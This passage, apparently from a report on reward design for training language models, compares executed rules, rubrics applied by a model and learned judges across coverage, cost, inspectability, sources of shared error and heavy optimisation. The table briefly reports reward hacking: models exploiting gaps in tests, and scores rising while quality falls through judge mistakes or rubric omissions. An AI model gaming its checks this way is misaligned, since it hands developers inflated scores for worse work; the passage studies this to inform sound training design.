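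### Rules, rubrics and learned judges compared

Developers can combine these methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used both exact checks for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. The table compares the three methods separately. Most of the evidence on how rubrics behave in long training runs comes from rubrics that models wrote.

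| | Executed rules | Rubrics written by people and applied by a model | Learned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what a program can check | Most tasks, but only the qualities listed | Any answer, including ones the judge cannot assess well |
| Cost | Cheap to run, but thorough tests take effort to write | Expert time for each rubric, plus a model's verdicts on every answer | Many labels at the start and more as the generator changes |
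| Inspectability | Anyone who can code can read and rerun the check | People can read the criteria, but not how the model reaches its verdicts | Developers can find faults only by testing |
| Source of shared error | A model that writes the tests, especially after seeing the code | The model that applies the rubric, and people who adjust it to the generator's outputs | The base model, the training answers and the labels |
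| Heavy optimisation | Worked for 10,400 steps in R1-Zero, but unchecked qualities suffered and gaps in tests remain exploitable | The score can keep rising while quality falls, through the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions | The score can keep rising while quality falls, and DeepSeek limited its use to 400 steps |
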